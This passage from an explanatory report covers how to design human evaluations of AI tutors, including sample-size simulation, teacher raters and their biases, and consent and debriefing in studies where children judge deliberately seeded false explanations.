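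Judgments of the same explanation also tend to be similar. If all 655 judgments concern the same ten mistakes, the hospital will learn little about the chatbot's future mistakes. It would do better to test more mistakes with fewer readers for each.

A sample-size formula that accounts for variation among both readers and explanations soon becomes awkward. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend simulation instead. The evaluator assumes a true difference between two systems and a realistic amount of variation among raters and items, generates thousands of simulated sets of results, and counts how many are significant on the planned statistical test. If fewer than about 80% are, the study is too small.

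This method showed that the most common design in their survey of 2019 papers, with three raters and 100 items, was usually too small to detect a difference of less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small studies also tend to exaggerate differences, because only an unusually large difference is statistically significant in a small sample. Practice has hardly improved. Mei and colleagues found that the typical paper still used three raters, and that none of the 284 papers included a calculation of the sample size needed.

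### Teachers as raters

Developers of AI tutors often ask teachers to judge them. *SPHERE* (2025) summarises an early Google evaluation in which about 60 experts in teaching assessed roughly 1,500 replies using nine questions, such as whether the reply encouraged the student to engage. At least three people rated each reply, and the majority decided. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.3, so another panel might have judged many of the replies differently.

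Google's *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) used two groups of educators. In the first stage, 189 of them played students in 49 scenarios and talked to two models in turn without knowing which was which. In the second, 206 educators and experts read the conversations, completed a 25-item rubric and chose the better tutor. About three people judged each pair of conversations.

The two stages gave different rankings. The people playing students found Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally good at helping them reach their learning goals, while the people reading the conversations clearly preferred Gemini. One educator thought a lazy student would have loved ChatGPT-4o but judged it "not good at all" as a tutor.

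The disagreement is evidence that people judge a tutor differently when they are using it. It doesn't show which group was right, because nobody tested whether people learned anything from either model. Google was also testing its own model, Gemini, with a rubric it had developed in consultation with outside specialists. It had recently trained Gemini to teach better, possibly by criteria similar to those in the rubric.

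Teachers are experts in teaching, but may not notice every mistake about the subject. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, warn that learners, and often teachers, find it hard to detect flawed feedback that looks helpful. Their examples come from language learning, where a chatbot might correct a verb but give the wrong reason for the student's error. They don't measure how often teachers miss such flaws. An evaluator could measure this by planting errors in the material teachers rate.

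People who work with a system may also grow fond of it. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, one supervising tutor said they were disappointed when a session did not include the AI's suggestions. The suggestions may well have been good, but a tutor who has come to rely on them should not also rate them. Independent teachers can rate the messages without knowing which came from the AI.

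### Studies with children

An evaluation for children needs the same steps and more care. A parent or guardian has to consent, and the child should also agree and be free to stop at any time. Researchers should state plainly in the consent form that some of the explanations will be false, since this is what a parent would most want to know and a description like "We are testing an educational chatbot" omits it.

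Existing tutoring transcripts can reduce the number of children an evaluator has to recruit. The research institute Ai2 has released 462 de-identified transcripts of mathematics tutoring with American pupils in grades 2 to 7, whose parents had agreed to a research clause. Twenty-seven teachers marked more than 1,500 important moments in them. An evaluator can use the transcripts to find out where children get stuck, but not how the same children would respond to a different explanation.

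Researchers also have to decide what to tell the children. They can honestly say, "Some of these answers are wrong, and your job is to spot them," but this will probably make the children more careful than they are at home. The acceptance rates would then be too low, though the evaluator could still compare two models fairly if the children heard the same instructions for both. That seems better than deceiving children to get a more realistic rate.

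Before a child leaves, the researchers must correct every seeded error the child saw and every mistake the model made on its own. Reading out the right answer may not be enough, since the trainee teachers in Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's study learned the right idea about force without giving up the wrong one. A researcher should say which explanation was false and why it seems sensible, give the correct one, and ask the child to use it on a new example. If the child still gives the wrong answer, the researcher should try again. Children who stop early need the same correction. Some false claims, such as those about medicines or electrical sockets, are too dangerous to use at all because the correction might fail.

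Researchers should also return a week later to check that the correction worked, and help any child for whom it didn't.

Adults can't stand in for children, even if they are teachers who know children well. An adult may reject the false explanation that Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons because they remember learning about Earth's tilt at school, or accept it because they have believed it for 30 years. A 7-year-old may have no view at all. Adult results could therefore be too high or too low, and the evaluator wouldn't know which. Adults can test the instructions and weed out explanations that confuse even them, but the acceptance rates and transfer scores have to come from children of the right age, with 9-year-olds reported separately from 14-year-olds.

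Evaluators usually recruit children by class, and classmates share a teacher and a syllabus. If the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.1, 25 pupils from one class provide about as much information as seven unrelated children. Recruiting five pupils from each of five schools would be harder to arrange but would provide more information.
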